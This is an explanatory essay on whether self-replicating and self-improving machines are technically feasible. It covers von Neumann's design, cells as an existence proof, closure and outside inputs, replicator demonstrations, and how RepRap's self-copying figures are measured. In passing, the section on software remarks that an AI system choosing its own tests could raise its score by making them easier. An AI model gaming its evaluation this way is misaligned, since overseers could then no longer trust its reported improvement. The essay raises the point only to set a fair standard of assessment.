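# Self-replicating, self-improving machines: whether they are technically feasible and how to assess the gap

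## What it means for a machine to copy itself and to improve itself

A self-replicating machine makes a working copy of itself, and that copy can make further copies. A self-improving machine changes itself to perform better, or builds a successor that does. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machine self-replication in the late 1940s, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines. Engineers have since drawn up plans for factories that would copy themselves on the Moon, and hobbyists have built RepRap, an open-design 3D printer that prints some of its own parts. In artificial intelligence (AI), self-replication includes programs copying themselves between computers, and self-improvement includes AI systems doing some of the research behind their successors.

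Sceptics say that nobody has demonstrated either ability in AI, and that talk of them rests on faith in resources. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* made an early version of this argument in 2014, calling the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence outruns human intelligence, a "faith-based initiative". It said that many science-fiction films share the same reasoning, that computers are improving so fast that thinking machines must arrive. Freddie deBoer's essay *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event* argues that predictions of AI catastrophe depend on a sudden development that makes self-improvement possible, and that current models show no sign of one. People who think the gap is closing fast cite AI laboratories' own measurements of how much research their models now do.

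The dispute over feasibility is partly about what kind of gap remains. A technical constraint is a gap that nobody knows how to close, or that is impossible to close under the laws of physics or logic. A resource assumption is the premise that more money, computing power or time will close a gap, whether or not anyone knows how.

The debate over self-replicating, self-improving machines involves four claims: that a physical machine can copy itself, that software can copy itself, that a system can improve itself, and that a single system can do both over many generations. A generation is one round of copying in which existing machines make new ones. Each claim needs its own evidence. A program that duplicates its files is not evidence that a robot can make an electric motor, and a printer could copy its own brackets for ten generations without getting any better at printing. A capability counts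 as "demonstrated" if someone observed it in a real run, declared everything that came from outside the system, and left enough detail for others to check.

### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann started from the observation that living things reproduce and their descendants have become more complex over long periods, while machines seem to make things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of that machine as well as the rules for building it. By this reasoning, each generation of machines should be simpler than the last.

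In his September 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann turned self-replication into a definite problem. Suppose about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in large numbers in a reservoir. Can someone assemble these parts into a machine that will then build an exact copy of itself from the same reservoir? He answered yes, with a design that has four components.

1. The constructor, A, takes a description of any machine, collects parts and builds that machine. A is a universal constructor: it can build anything in a given class, itself included, from a description, raw material and energy.
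2. The copier, B, takes any description and makes a duplicate of it. B does not act on what the description specifies, much as a photocopier does not follow the recipe on the page.
3. The controller, C, runs the other two in order. It has A build the machine described, has B copy the description, puts the copy inside the new machine and cuts the new machine loose.
4. The stored description, written φ(X) for a machine X, is a chain of parts that works like a punched tape.

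Now let X be the combination A + B + C itself, and insert its description:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → two machines, each (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

None of the three working components can reproduce on its own, but the combination can. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks edited and published in 1966 in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann had A destroy the description as it reads it, so the number of copies matters. Burks worked out that if the process provides only two copies, A uses up one and the offspring takes the other, leaving the parent unable to reproduce again. With three, parent and offspring each end up with a copy, and only then can the population grow.

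Von Neumann's machine copies itself using a tape that describes A, B and C but not the tape itself. A follows the tape as instructions, and B copies it for the offspring without needing to be told what is on it. This design answers an old objection that no machine can copy itself, because it would need a description of itself, and that description, being part of the machine, would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the whole field, lists this objection among the standard arguments for impossibility. The definition isn't circular either, because von Neumann specified A, B and C so that they work for any X, and only afterwards chose an X that refers to them.

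The same arrangement lets a machine pass on a change. If the machine carries an extra device D that does some other job, its tape contains φ(A + B + C + D). When a random error alters the part of the tape that describes D, the offspring has a modified device, D′, and a tape that specifies D′, so all later descendants inherit the change. An error in the part that describes A, B or C will usually make the offspring sterile. Damage to D itself is not inherited if the tape is intact, because the offspring is built from the tape. Von Neumann compared the tape to a gene several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

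The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* report that von Neumann regarded bare replication as trivial, since crystals manage it, and wanted the logical requirements for machines that can evolve. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early designs, adds that he wanted machines able to do arbitrary useful work besides reproducing, with the work growing more complex as they evolved. But an inherited change need not be an improvement. Among the five questions he set himself about automata, von Neumann promised firm positive answers on whether one automaton can build another, whether one can build every other, and whether one can build itself. He did not promise a firm answer on whether such machines can progress from less efficient to more efficient types, because he had no satisfactory definition of "efficiency".

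### What the proof settles and what it leaves out

Floating parts are awkward to reason about, so von Neumann took up a suggestion by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam and moved to a setting he could treat exactly, the cellular automaton. This is a grid of squares, each in one of a fixed number of states. At each tick, every square changes according to its own state and its neighbours'. Von Neumann's grid had 29 states per square. A machine in this grid is a pattern of states, and it builds by setting distant squares to the right states. Von Neumann worked on the manuscript from late 1952 into 1953 but never completed the design; Burks supplied the missing steps.

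The design was not fully implemented until 1995, when Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili published a version in which each grid square could take 32 states, slightly more than in the original. The machine's body occupied 6,329 squares and its tape 145,315. One copy took about 63 billion ticks, so many that its makers had not seen it finish. The machine also failed to return to its starting state, so it could copy itself only once. Later designs removed that limit, and since 2008 a faster simulation method has let an ordinary computer complete a copy in minutes.

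Together, the proof and the programs show that it is logically possible for a machine to build its equal. They refute the regress argument and the claim that machines can only make simpler machines. Von Neumann thought that claim held only below some threshold of complexity. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but warned that the figure depends on what counts as a part. The 1995 machine needed about 150,000 squares, including its tape, though a square with 32 possible states is hardly comparable to a girder or a switch.

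The proof leaves out most of what an engineer would worry about. Von Neumann acknowledged the largest omission, writing that by taking the parts as given he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. The machine finds its parts ready-made in the reservoir and doesn't have to produce them from ore. Von Neumann also left fuel and energy out of his first design, and thought of adding a battery later as one more elementary part.

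The grid also leaves out wear and error, since every square follows its rule every time. Real machines make mistakes, and the more parts a machine has to place, the more likely its copy is to contain one. A machine that places a million parts, misplaces one in a million on average, and cannot correct its mistakes will make a faultless copy in only about 37% of attempts. Von Neumann told his Illinois audience that no practical automaton is really reliable, and that good design consists largely in keeping most failures from being fatal.

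Precision is a related difficulty, and it affects the tape and the body differently. A digital tape can record precise numbers with crude equipment. Thirty two-state devices, each accurate only to within about 10%, can record a number to one part in a billion. The body lacks this protection, so a worn cutter makes a slightly worse cutter, which the offspring then uses. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) develops mathematics for the physical side of replication, including how errors propagate when a system makes and assembles its own parts.

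*Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) proposes a mechanical design for von Neumann's constructor and copier. It breaks them into 19 small machines made from eight types of block: seven sorters, eight recyclers, a stick-maker, a copier, a decoder and a builder. Most of the machines fit in a space of about 120 blocks, so the whole set comes to roughly two thousand. The paper claims that self-replication is within reach of current technology, but it does not present working hardware. It names jamming, which cannot happen in the cellular automaton, as one of the biggest problems.

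Larger schemes are further off. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) stated that nobody had built a self-replicating factory and that one might not be feasible for a long time. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) also distinguished between formally proving that such a machine can exist and actually building one. It noted that the robots built by then, such as small ones that assemble copies of themselves from modules, start from prefabricated parts.

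### Living cells as an existence proof

Living cells have made copies of themselves from simple materials for more than three billion years. Freitas and Merkle report the argument that living organisms are machines, so the Earth's biosphere proves that machines can reproduce. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017) likewise discusses von Neumann's self-replicating factory in its account of how bacteria grow. If cells obey ordinary physics and chemistry, then physics permits self-replication, even when energy, wear and error are taken into account. Cells are therefore a stronger reply than the cellular automaton to claims that self-replication is impossible.

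The example of the living cell supports much weaker conclusions about engineered machines. A cell works in water, at a scale of microns, and makes its parts from smaller molecules. This does not establish whether a system of steel, copper and silicon can also copy itself, since such a system needs furnaces, machine tools and chip plants whose work has no close counterpart in a cell. Von Neumann insisted that an automaton is only good or bad relative to its surroundings, and broth is a very favorable environment for a bacterium.

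Cells also do not show that people could design a replicator. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (Shirt-Ediss, 2016) describes even the simplest present-day cells as bewilderingly complex. They function only because membrane, metabolism and genetic information are closely coupled, and Shirt-Ediss doubts that anyone could develop the three separately and join them at the end. An engineer who hopes to perfect the mine, the factory and the control software one at a time might take that as a warning, though it is only an analogy. The timescale is also discouraging, since Shirt-Ediss puts about 500 million years between a stable early Earth and the first fossil evidence of cells. The improvement that followed came from random variation and selection across enormous numbers of generations, not from bacteria redesigning their offspring.

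### Closure

The useful measure of self-copying is closure, the share of what a copy needs that the system supplies itself. Builders of self-copying printers call parts supplied from outside "vitamins". Total independence is the wrong test, since even a cell needs food. The mathematician John Kemeny, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, observed that neither a machine nor a human being can create its like out of nothing.

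Closure comes in several forms, and a machine can be strong in one and weak in another. Human labour counts as an outside input in all of them. Material closure means that the system makes its own materials and parts, such as refined metal, bearings, motors and chips. Energy closure means that it supplies its own power and makes the equipment that captures it. Information closure means that it holds a complete description of itself and makes the decisions a human operator would otherwise make.

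Von Neumann's floating automaton has complete information closure but almost no material closure, since every part arrives finished, and the model does not account for energy. A well-equipped machine shop is nearly the reverse. Its dozen or so machine tools can together cut almost all of their own parts, but people plan the work, run the machines and assemble the parts. Samuel Butler argued in his 1872 novel *Erewhon* that machines can count as reproducing even if they need people, because red clover needs the bumblebee and nobody says that clover cannot reproduce. We can accept his use of "reproduce" and still list human help among the things the machines depend on.

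### Software, and improvement

For an AI system, the description is already a file. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone with access to them can copy them exactly. A scaffold, an ordinary program around the model, gives it tools, memory and instructions. Copying the weights and the scaffold corresponds to the job of von Neumann's copier, B. The computer, electricity and operating system that the copy needs before it can do anything come from outside, and they take the place of his constructor. Freitas and Merkle date self-copying software to the 1960s, well before worms and viruses spread across personal computers and the internet. It is still unclear what an AI system can do on machines that nobody has prepared for it.

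Self-improvement means that a system changes itself, or builds its successor, so that it does better on tests it did not choose. The tests must come from elsewhere because a system that chooses its own can raise its score by making them easier. The change may be only to the scaffold, or it may involve training new weights. Self-improvement is recursive only when each gain also makes the system better at producing the next one. A program that gets faster at sorting photographs has improved, but this won't lead to further gains unless sorting photographs helps it write better programs.

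Recursive improvement can still slow down, because the remaining problems may get harder faster than the system gets better at solving them. If the first round adds 10 points to some score and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20. The gain would grow without limit if each round added more than the last.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the classic argument for the second outcome. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same. In a passage reproduced in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*, Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.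 The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention humans need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The missed date does not refute the argument, but the argument supports less than its conclusion suggests. It assumes that an ultraintelligent machine already exists, so it gives no reason to expect the first one. It then shows that better designs are possible, but an "explosion" also requires that successive gains do not shrink. The argument is also only about design and does not address who makes the chips.

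Good's machine can therefore improve its successors without copying itself, and a replicator can copy itself without improving. Freitas and Merkle want replicators that do not improve themselves. They consider mutation and evolution highly undesirable in molecular assemblers, the tiny manufacturing machines that most interest them, and describe replication as something that can be fully planned, with no random variation. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) classes machines that improve with each generation as a special case of self-replicating machines. This case is the hardest to engineer because the system must copy its description accurately enough for the offspring to work, but also change that description and reliably tell better changes from worse ones.

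## Deciding where the machine ends and what it may be given

Whether something replicates depends on where it is. *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (2009) gives the example of snowshoe hares, which breed well in a northern forest, poorly in a desert and not at all in deep space. The paper treats self-replication as a property of a system together with its surroundings, and as a matter of degree. Anyone assessing a machine therefore has to decide what belongs to the machine and what to its surroundings.

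Almost anything replicates in rich enough surroundings. A brick would replicate in a factory that duplicated whatever someone put into it. In a cellular automaton whose rule switches on every square next to an active one, a single active square soon fills the grid with copies of itself. A computer program can copy itself by calling the operating system's copy command. Freitas and Merkle quote the biologist Richard Dawkins's definition of a replicator as anything "of which copies are made", which includes all three examples.

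If the surroundings must be bare rock and sunlight, almost nothing replicates. Even plants need water and air.

Burks, von Neumann's editor, proposed excluding the trivial cases by defining a self-reproducing automaton as one that is also a Turing machine, meaning that it can carry out any computation. The computer scientist Christopher Langton objected that this also excludes every natural organism, because nobody had shown that any of them meets the requirement. *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* suggests comparing the simplest surroundings in which each system can replicate equally well. A cell needs raw materials and energy. A virus also needs a cell, so it is the more trivial replicator.

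### What to fix before the trial

An assessor should settle the boundary, the permitted inputs and the number of generations before looking at any results.

The boundary may have to enclose more than one machine. The same paper describes three hypothetical types of robot. Type A can build type B and can convert a B into a C. Type B can do nothing. Type C can convert a B into an A. Starting from a single A, the group can produce a second A, although no robot builds its own type directly. An assessor will therefore find self-replication only if the boundary is drawn around the group rather than around one robot.

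Permitted inputs are easiest to judge when the builder lists them in advance. Freitas and Merkle describe how Mike Collins, a graduate student at the University of Florida, did this in 2003–2004 when he set out to build a machine that would turn raw material into a copy of itself and of any tools it used. He allowed it unlimited outside energy and a large initial store of subassemblies, which he compared to yolk. He limited the number of materials it would have to refine and set a target of 90% information closure. *Mechanical Self-replication* similarly states the conditions for its simulated replicator, which has an essentially unlimited supply of ready-made blocks, some of which can push or glue other blocks, and works without gravity in a world where glued blocks never break apart.

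The number of generations in a trial matters because an initial stock of parts can hide a missing ability. Suppose a robot cannot make its own controller but starts with seven spares, and each robot shares what is left with its offspring. The first round of copying uses one spare, the second uses two and the third uses four. There are now eight robots and no spares, so the fourth round fails. A trial that ended after three rounds would have made it seem that the robots could keep copying themselves indefinitely.

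### What the demonstrations supplied and built

According to Freitas and Merkle, the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son, the physicist Roger Penrose, reported the first known physical replicator in 1957. They began with ground rules that excluded familiar chemical and physical chain reactions. The structure had to assemble its copy from simpler units in its surroundings. The same units had to be able to form more than one design, and the starting structure, or seed, had to determine which one appeared.

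Their simplest version used two shapes of block, A and B, cut from plywood or hard rubber, that slid along a track. Shaking the track did not make single blocks join. If the track also held a linked AB pair, collisions with it made loose blocks hook together into more AB pairs. Starting with a BA pair produced more BA pairs instead.

Lionel Penrose later designed a seed that could move in two dimensions, made of two upright columns held together by two hooks. When a loose column attached to the seed, it released one hook and set a blocking device so that only one more column could join. That column released the other hook, and the group of four split down the middle into two pairs.

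The Penroses supplied finished blocks, a track and all the energy, which came from shaking. The simplest blocks copied their own arrangement (AB or BA), a single bit of information. The design limits the number of generations only by the supply of loose blocks. In 1962 the mathematician Edward Moore built the basic model and found that it worked reasonably well, so the Penrose blocks count as a demonstration, though a modest one. The engineer Saul Griffith, whose replicating strings Freitas and Merkle place in the same tradition, wanted a more general system, whose copying was not tied to one particular object.

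Freitas and Merkle say that small devices that assemble themselves from a few simpler parts have proved "remarkably easy to build". A 1998 conference offered $1,000 for a self-replicating machine shown working on site. The rules required only a machine in some physical medium, so a set of Penrose blocks would apparently have qualified, but nobody entered. The prize was small, so this is weak evidence that such machines are hard to build.

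Robots that pick up and place parts do more of the work themselves, but early ones needed carefully prepared surroundings. In the 1950s the chemist Homer Jacobson modeled reproduction with train sets and electronic circuits (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Replication and Reproduction*). Gregory Chirikjian's group later built replicating robots from LEGO kits. *Concepts for 3D Printing-Based Self-Replicating Robot Command and Coordination Techniques* (2017) traces their progress from remote control, through supervised copying, to autonomous operation with machine vision. One of these robots assembled its copy from four components while following a track. *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* rates its ability to replicate as about zero where the track is missing or the parts are misplaced.

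In 2005, Victor Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University reported a better-known robot, a stack of four cubes, each 10 centimetres across. Every cube contained a microprocessor and the same instructions for connecting and swivelling, according to the Foresight Institute's *self replicating robots and degrees of self replication*. The robot bent over, took fresh cubes from feeders and stacked them into a second robot in about two and a half minutes. Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011) note in *Evolution of Things* that the copy can then act as a parent itself.

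The Cornell team supplied the cubes with motors, processors and programs already in them, and the table supplied the electricity. A person refilled the feeders as the robot emptied them. In the demonstration, one robot made another, and further generations would have needed someone to keep bringing cubes.

The parts in the Cornell experiment were also in known positions. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* treats disorder among the parts as a separate source of difficulty, since a robot that takes parts from a neat array has less to do than one that must find them and turn them the right way round. Xenobots cope with more disorder. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, described them as creatures less than a millimetre across, designed by an evolutionary algorithm and assembled from frog embryo cells. They wrote that xenobots could not replicate, but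 later that year Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that xenobots could.

Kriegman's team put swimming clusters of about 3,000 cells into a dish of loose frog cells. The clusters pushed loose cells into piles as they swam, and the larger piles developed into new swimming clusters within days. The researchers supplied living cells, a suitable liquid and a fresh batch of loose cells for each round. Ball-shaped clusters usually produced only one or two generations. A C-shape found by computer search raised the maximum to four generations. A line died out when its members could no longer gather piles big enough to develop into swimmers.

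Lattice robots are an attempt to build many kinds of machine from a few kinds of part. In 2022, Neil Gershenfeld's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published work on small robots that crawl like inchworms over a lattice of blocks, adding blocks as they go. The blocks carry power and data, so the robots can assemble them into a structure or another robot, including a larger one. The robots extend the surface they travel on as they build, so they need less preparation than a LEGO robot on a track. People still supplied the blocks, motors and electronics ready-made. The university said in its announcement that a fully autonomous self-replicating version was still years away, so this work has not yet produced successive unaided generations to count.

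### Ready-made modules and food

Freitas and Merkle distinguish fabrication, which makes parts, from assembly, which rearranges them. All of these demonstrations are assembly. The obvious objection is that they copy only the arrangement of the modules, and someone else has to make the modules. A Cornell robot contains four microprocessors and its copy contains four more, all made in a chip plant. Ten rounds of doubling would turn one robot into 1,024, but only if a factory supplied another 4,092 cubes.

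The usual reply is that living things depend on complex inputs too. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* points out that a bacterium seems to produce its copy from nothing only because its nutrients are invisible to the naked eye. They include amino acids, nucleic acids, lipids and sugars, and the bacterium cannot replicate without them. Many organisms also depend on other species. People cannot make nine of the amino acids they need, so they get them from plants and animals. On this view, robots that assemble modules differ from bacteria only in degree.

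This is a good answer to the claim that assembly from modules is not replication at all, but it does not make the robot equivalent to the bacterium. A bacterium builds itself from millions of small molecules, some of which, such as amino acids, also form without living things, whereas no natural process makes a microprocessor. The sources of supply also differ. The grass that a hare eats grows back because grass also reproduces, so the forest as a whole can keep going on sunlight, water, air and minerals. A factory that makes cubes does not make more factories, so the robot's supply chain would close in the same way only if the boundary included the industries that build and run such factories.

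### Classifications and measures

Freitas and Merkle offer the most detailed classification of physical replicators, with 137 design properties grouped into 12 dimensions under four main headings. The heading for inputs covers what controls the copying, where the information comes from and what materials or parts the replicator consumes. Other dimensions cover structure, energy, performance and the ability to evolve. They calculate that the scheme allows more than 10⁷⁰ subclasses of replicator. It is useful as a checklist because it shows how little two machines can have in common and still both be called self-replicating, but it does not rank replicators.

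Gershenson and Čejková classify replicators more simply, by what they can do. Standard-replicators only copy themselves, evo-replicators can also evolve by natural selection, and maker-replicators produce other goods as well. The classification doesn't take inputs into account, so a machine in any of the three groups might need a great deal of help or very little.

For a number, the simplest published measure is the degree of self-replication in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*:

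degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of a supplied part

When the parts vary, the paper recommends using the most complex one. It suggests that a bacterium might score in the millions and artificial replicators so far in the tens or hundreds. If we count blocks or cubes and ignore the connections between them, a Penrose pair scores 2 and the four-cube Cornell robot scores 4.

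The result depends heavily on what the assessor counts. Suppose a robot has 1,000 parts and 100 of them are inside a ready-made controller, its most complex input. The robot's degree is 10. If the supplier ships the controller as two equal halves, the degree rises to 20, although the robot only has to make one more joint. If the assessor also counts a million transistors on the controller's chip, the degree falls to just over 1. The paper acknowledges the problem and lists several ways to measure complexity, including the number of solid parts, the energy needed to make them and the length of the program that produces them.

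The ratio also doesn't measure how hard the supplied parts are to make. A xenobot of 3,000 cells scores about 3,000 if each cell counts as one part, far above the Cornell robot, even though each cell is enormously complicated and came from a frog. A fuller measure by Lee, Moses and Chirikjian, reported in *Concepts for 3D Printing-Based Self-Replicating Robot Command and Coordination Techniques*, also accounts for how evenly the complexity is spread among the modules. It would give a lower score to a simple frame built around one sophisticated supplied unit, but it would not correct the xenobot's score, because the xenobot's parts are all similar.

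*A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* ignores internal complexity and measures the effect on the population. For any two settings, it takes

replicability = log (presence of the system over time in setting 1 ÷ presence over the same time in setting 2)

where "presence" means, roughly, how much of the setting consists of things sufficiently like the system. To measure self-replicability, setting 1 contains the system at the start and setting 2 is as similar as possible but lacks it. A score of zero means that the system's presence made no difference to its future numbers.

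This works for crystals, which can also form without a seed. It is less helpful for robots, which never appear by chance. The paper assigns an infinite value to any system that can arise only if someone inserts it, so the score cannot distinguish robots that replicate well from those that replicate poorly. The formula is more useful for comparing the same robot in two settings. If its total presence over a day is eight times as great with full feeders as with empty ones, its replicability with full feeders relative to empty ones is log 8, or about 2.1, which measures how much the robot depends on the feeders.

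### Moving the boundary afterwards

Researchers can agree on every fact about a run and still disagree about whether it counts as self-replication. In the Cornell experiment, the population measure does not distinguish between a person who refills the feeders and surroundings that happen to contain unlimited cubes. Lee and Chirikjian, quoted in the Cornell paper, call a system "replicating" but not "self-replicating" if an external agent controls any of the process. Either definition works if the assessor adopts it before the trial.

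The common error is to decide what counts as part of the machine, and what it may be given, only after the trial. Suppose a company claims that its robot can build a copy of itself. In the trial, the robot assembles everything except the circuit boards, and a technician twice frees a stuck arm. The company then calls the boards "vitamins" (parts supplied from outside), counts the technician as part of the system, and declares the trial a success. The trial showed only that a robot and a technician can assemble most of another robot when given the boards. Critics make the same error if they accept supplied circuit boards at the start and then dismiss a successful run because the robot did not make its own chips, though they can ask for that in the next trial.

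Counting a part as a supplied input, rather than something the machine must make, is reasonable if done openly and in advance. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* recommends this for space missions, which could make heavy structural parts on site and bring light components, such as computers and lasers, from Earth. It adds that this dependence is safer because the machines cannot multiply without limit. The claim is then only that the system makes its own structure, which a trial can test.

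A less obvious version of the error is to draw the boundary differently for the parent and the offspring. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack at Brandeis University used a computer to evolve designs for simple crawling robots, then printed the bodies in plastic. People added components such as motors, power sources and electronics. Freitas and Merkle credit the project with a complete cycle of a robotic system designing and making new robots, but they do not accept it as self-replication. The parent system included a computer, a printer and human assemblers, but the offspring was a crawler that could not design or print anything. An assessor can catch this error by checking that everything counted as part of the parent is also part of the copy.

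### The outside inputs to record

The assessor should record everything each generation received from outside, including what the rules permitted, because a permitted input may be the one that limits the next generation.

| Outside input | What to record | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Mass and purity of everything the system did not dig up or refine itself | Water, air, lubricants and chemical reagents |
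| Parts | Number and type of finished components, starting with the most complex | Spares that the first machine carried from the start |
| Energy | Amount used, and who made the equipment that supplied it | Shaking, heating or a powered floor |
| Information | Designs, programs and decisions that came from people or outside computers | Remote operators who step in when the machine hesitates |
| Labour | Hours that people spent loading, moving, assembling and supervising | Refilling feeders and clearing jams |
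| Repair | Worn tools and failed parts that someone replaced | Maintenance between runs |
| Prepared site | Tracks, feeders, level floors, clean rooms and controlled temperatures | Parts already laid out in the right place and the right way up |

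## How much of itself a 3D printer copies

The Penrose blocks and the Cornell robot assembled copies from parts that someone else had made. RepRap, an open-design 3D printer, instead makes many of the parts for another printer, and people assemble them. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the project. *Can You 3D Print a 3D Printer?* (Douglas and Bertasius, 2024) dates its launch to 2005. *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper* (Bowyer, 2006) said that the machine, if successful, would be an instance of von Neumann's universal constructor.

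### How RepRap works and what it has copied

A RepRap printer is a robot that builds objects from melted plastic. A motor pushes a plastic filament, 3 mm thick in the early models, into a heated chamber, where it melts and comes out through a nozzle with a hole half a millimetre wide. The nozzle lays down the object in thin layers, each on top of the last. A program on an ordinary computer calculates the movements in advance by cutting a digital model into horizontal slices and finding an outline and a zigzag filling path for each one.

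Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) explain in *RepRap* that they chose printing with melted plastic partly because a printer might be able to copy the equipment for it. They rejected methods that need lasers or inkjet heads, which the machine was unlikely to be able to make. They also ruled out cutting parts from solid blocks, because the cutting forces require a massive cast base. Laying down soft plastic takes very little force, so a light frame is enough. However, the nozzle melts the same plastic that holds the printer together, so the designers had to put an insulator between the nozzle and the plastic parts.

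The team built the first production model, Darwin, in May 2007, with plastic parts from a commercial printer. In 2008 Darwin printed all but one of the plastic parts for a second machine. People assembled that machine, and it then printed the missing part, a belt tensioner, for itself. The print took about 20 minutes and finished on 29 May 2008. The second machine worked as well as the first, which showed that one printer could make the plastic parts of another, though the second machine itself made only one printer part.

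Four RepRaps existed at the start of 2008. Two and a half years later, Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 machines derived from the design. They could not tell how many had come from another RepRap, because many people made their first printer from laser-cut parts or bought one from a company. The estimate is good evidence that the design was popular, but it does not show how many generations of copying there had been.

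The printed parts are mostly the brackets that hold the frame together, and some small pieces such as gears. Almost everything else is made elsewhere.

| Outside input | What an early RepRap needed |
|---|---|
| Material | Refined plastic, already drawn into filament of even thickness |
| Parts | Steel rods, nuts, bolts, washers, belts, bearings, motors, circuit boards, a temperature sensor, a heater and a brass nozzle |
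| Energy | About 60 watts, through a bought power supply |
| Information | Design files, slicing software and a computer to run it |
| Labour | Buying parts, assembling the machine, adjusting it and unloading finished prints |
| Repair | Someone to fit spares, though the printer can make the plastic ones |
| Prepared site | An ordinary room, if the plastic is one that does not curl as it cools |

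### What the percentages count

Jones and colleagues report that 48% of the machine's parts, by number, are printed, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. Those fasteners make up 73% of all the parts, and including them lowers the printed share to 13%. For example, a machine of 1,000 parts would have 730 fasteners, 130 printed parts and 140 other bought parts, so the printed share without fasteners would be 130 out of 270, or 48%.

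The figure comes from *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, a doctoral thesis by team member Sells (2009), who excluded fasteners because the machine needed them in its early development phase. Jones and colleagues add that people could glue the frame together instead, although the printer would then be harder to service. That is a fair reason to leave fasteners out, but people often omit the qualification. Wittbrodt, Glover and colleagues (2013), in *Life-cycle economic analysis of distributed manufacturing with open-source 3-D printers*, say simply that RepRaps can manufacture half of their own parts. Reading the figure as half of the plastic brackets and gears would be a worse mistake, since Darwin printed all of those for its copy except the belt tensioner.

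Two teams can also apply the same rule and get different answers. Jones and colleagues put RepRap's second model, Mendel, at 48% by part count, excluding fasteners. Goudswaard, Hicks and colleagues (2017) put it at 38% by the same measure in *Realisation of Self-Replicating Production Resources Through Tight Coupling of Manufacturing Technologies*. Different definitions of a single part could explain the gap. For example, a motor with its cable and plug could count as one part or three.

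The highest figures belong to Snappy, a later RepRap design whose plastic pieces clip together and so need almost no screws. These figures are percentages of the number of parts, though people sometimes say that Snappy prints 73% of itself by volume. Hackaday's *The Most Self Replicating RepRap Yet* (2015) reported 73% without saying what the percentage measured. RepRapWiki's *Snappy* gives 72% "by parts". It gives about 57 printed parts and lists 22 bought items, not counting the wiring, and 57 out of 79 is 72%. Guinness World Records' *Most 3D-printed 3D printer* reports that 86 of the 110 pieces in another version were printed, or 78%.

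RepRapWiki raises its figure to 79% if the count includes the printed chains that guide the cables. Reaching 79% would mean counting about 26 more plastic pieces. The printer can make the same kinds of parts as before, and it still needs the same 22 bought items.

### One printer, four scores

Snappy's builders published a priced list of everything in it, which makes it a good test of how much the choice of measure matters. RepRapWiki's *Snappy Buyers Guide* lists a total of about $292, before shipping and labour. The five motors cost $65, the controller electronics $45, the heated nozzle assembly $32, and the glass plate $22. The 2.4 kg of plastic for the printed parts costs $72.

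The guide does not list the weights of the bought items, so the weights used here are illustrative: 1.4 kg for the motors, 0.5 kg for the power supply, 0.3 kg each for the steel rods and the glass, and 0.3 kg for the rest. The count of manufacturing processes is also illustrative. A short list of those needed to make all the parts would include printing plastic, which Snappy does, and nine that it does not: threading steel rod, making sheet glass, machining metal, grinding bearings, stamping sheet metal, drawing wire, winding coils, etching circuit boards and fabricating chips.

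| Measure | Printed | Whole machine | Printed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 57 | 79 | 72% |
| Mass (bought items illustrative) | 2.4 kg | 5.2 kg | 46% |
| Cost of materials and parts | $72 | $292 | 25% |
| Manufacturing processes (illustrative) | 1 | 10 | 10% |

The printer therefore makes most of its parts by count but performs few of the processes needed to build a copy. Even the lower scores overstate how much of itself it copies. The $72 pays for filament, which the printer does not make, so all of the $292 goes to outside suppliers. The list of processes also counts chipmaking as one process, but Ellery, in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, puts the number in a modern chip factory at around 30. Counting those separately would cut Snappy's share to under 3%.

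The printed share by mass can also mislead because it can rise without the machine printing more of itself. Jones and colleagues report that Darwin weighs 14 kg and contains 1,200 millilitres of printed parts, while Mendel weighs 7 kg and contains 1,110 millilitres. If the parts are solid and the plastic weighs about 1.25 grams per millilitre, printed parts make up roughly 11% of Darwin's mass and 20% of Mendel's. Mendel's share is nearly double, although it contains slightly less printed plastic, because the designers made the rest of the machine lighter. Its share by part count did not change. A Hackaday reader noticed that adding ten times as much plastic in useless parts would also raise Snappy's score, to about 96%.

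The best measure depends on what the assessor wants to know. Cost helps someone decide whether to print a printer or buy one, while mass matters more if the missing parts have to be shipped. For self-replication, the number of processes is the most informative of the four measures, because a copy that lacks an essential part, such as a motor, cannot print anything even if it has all its plastic parts.

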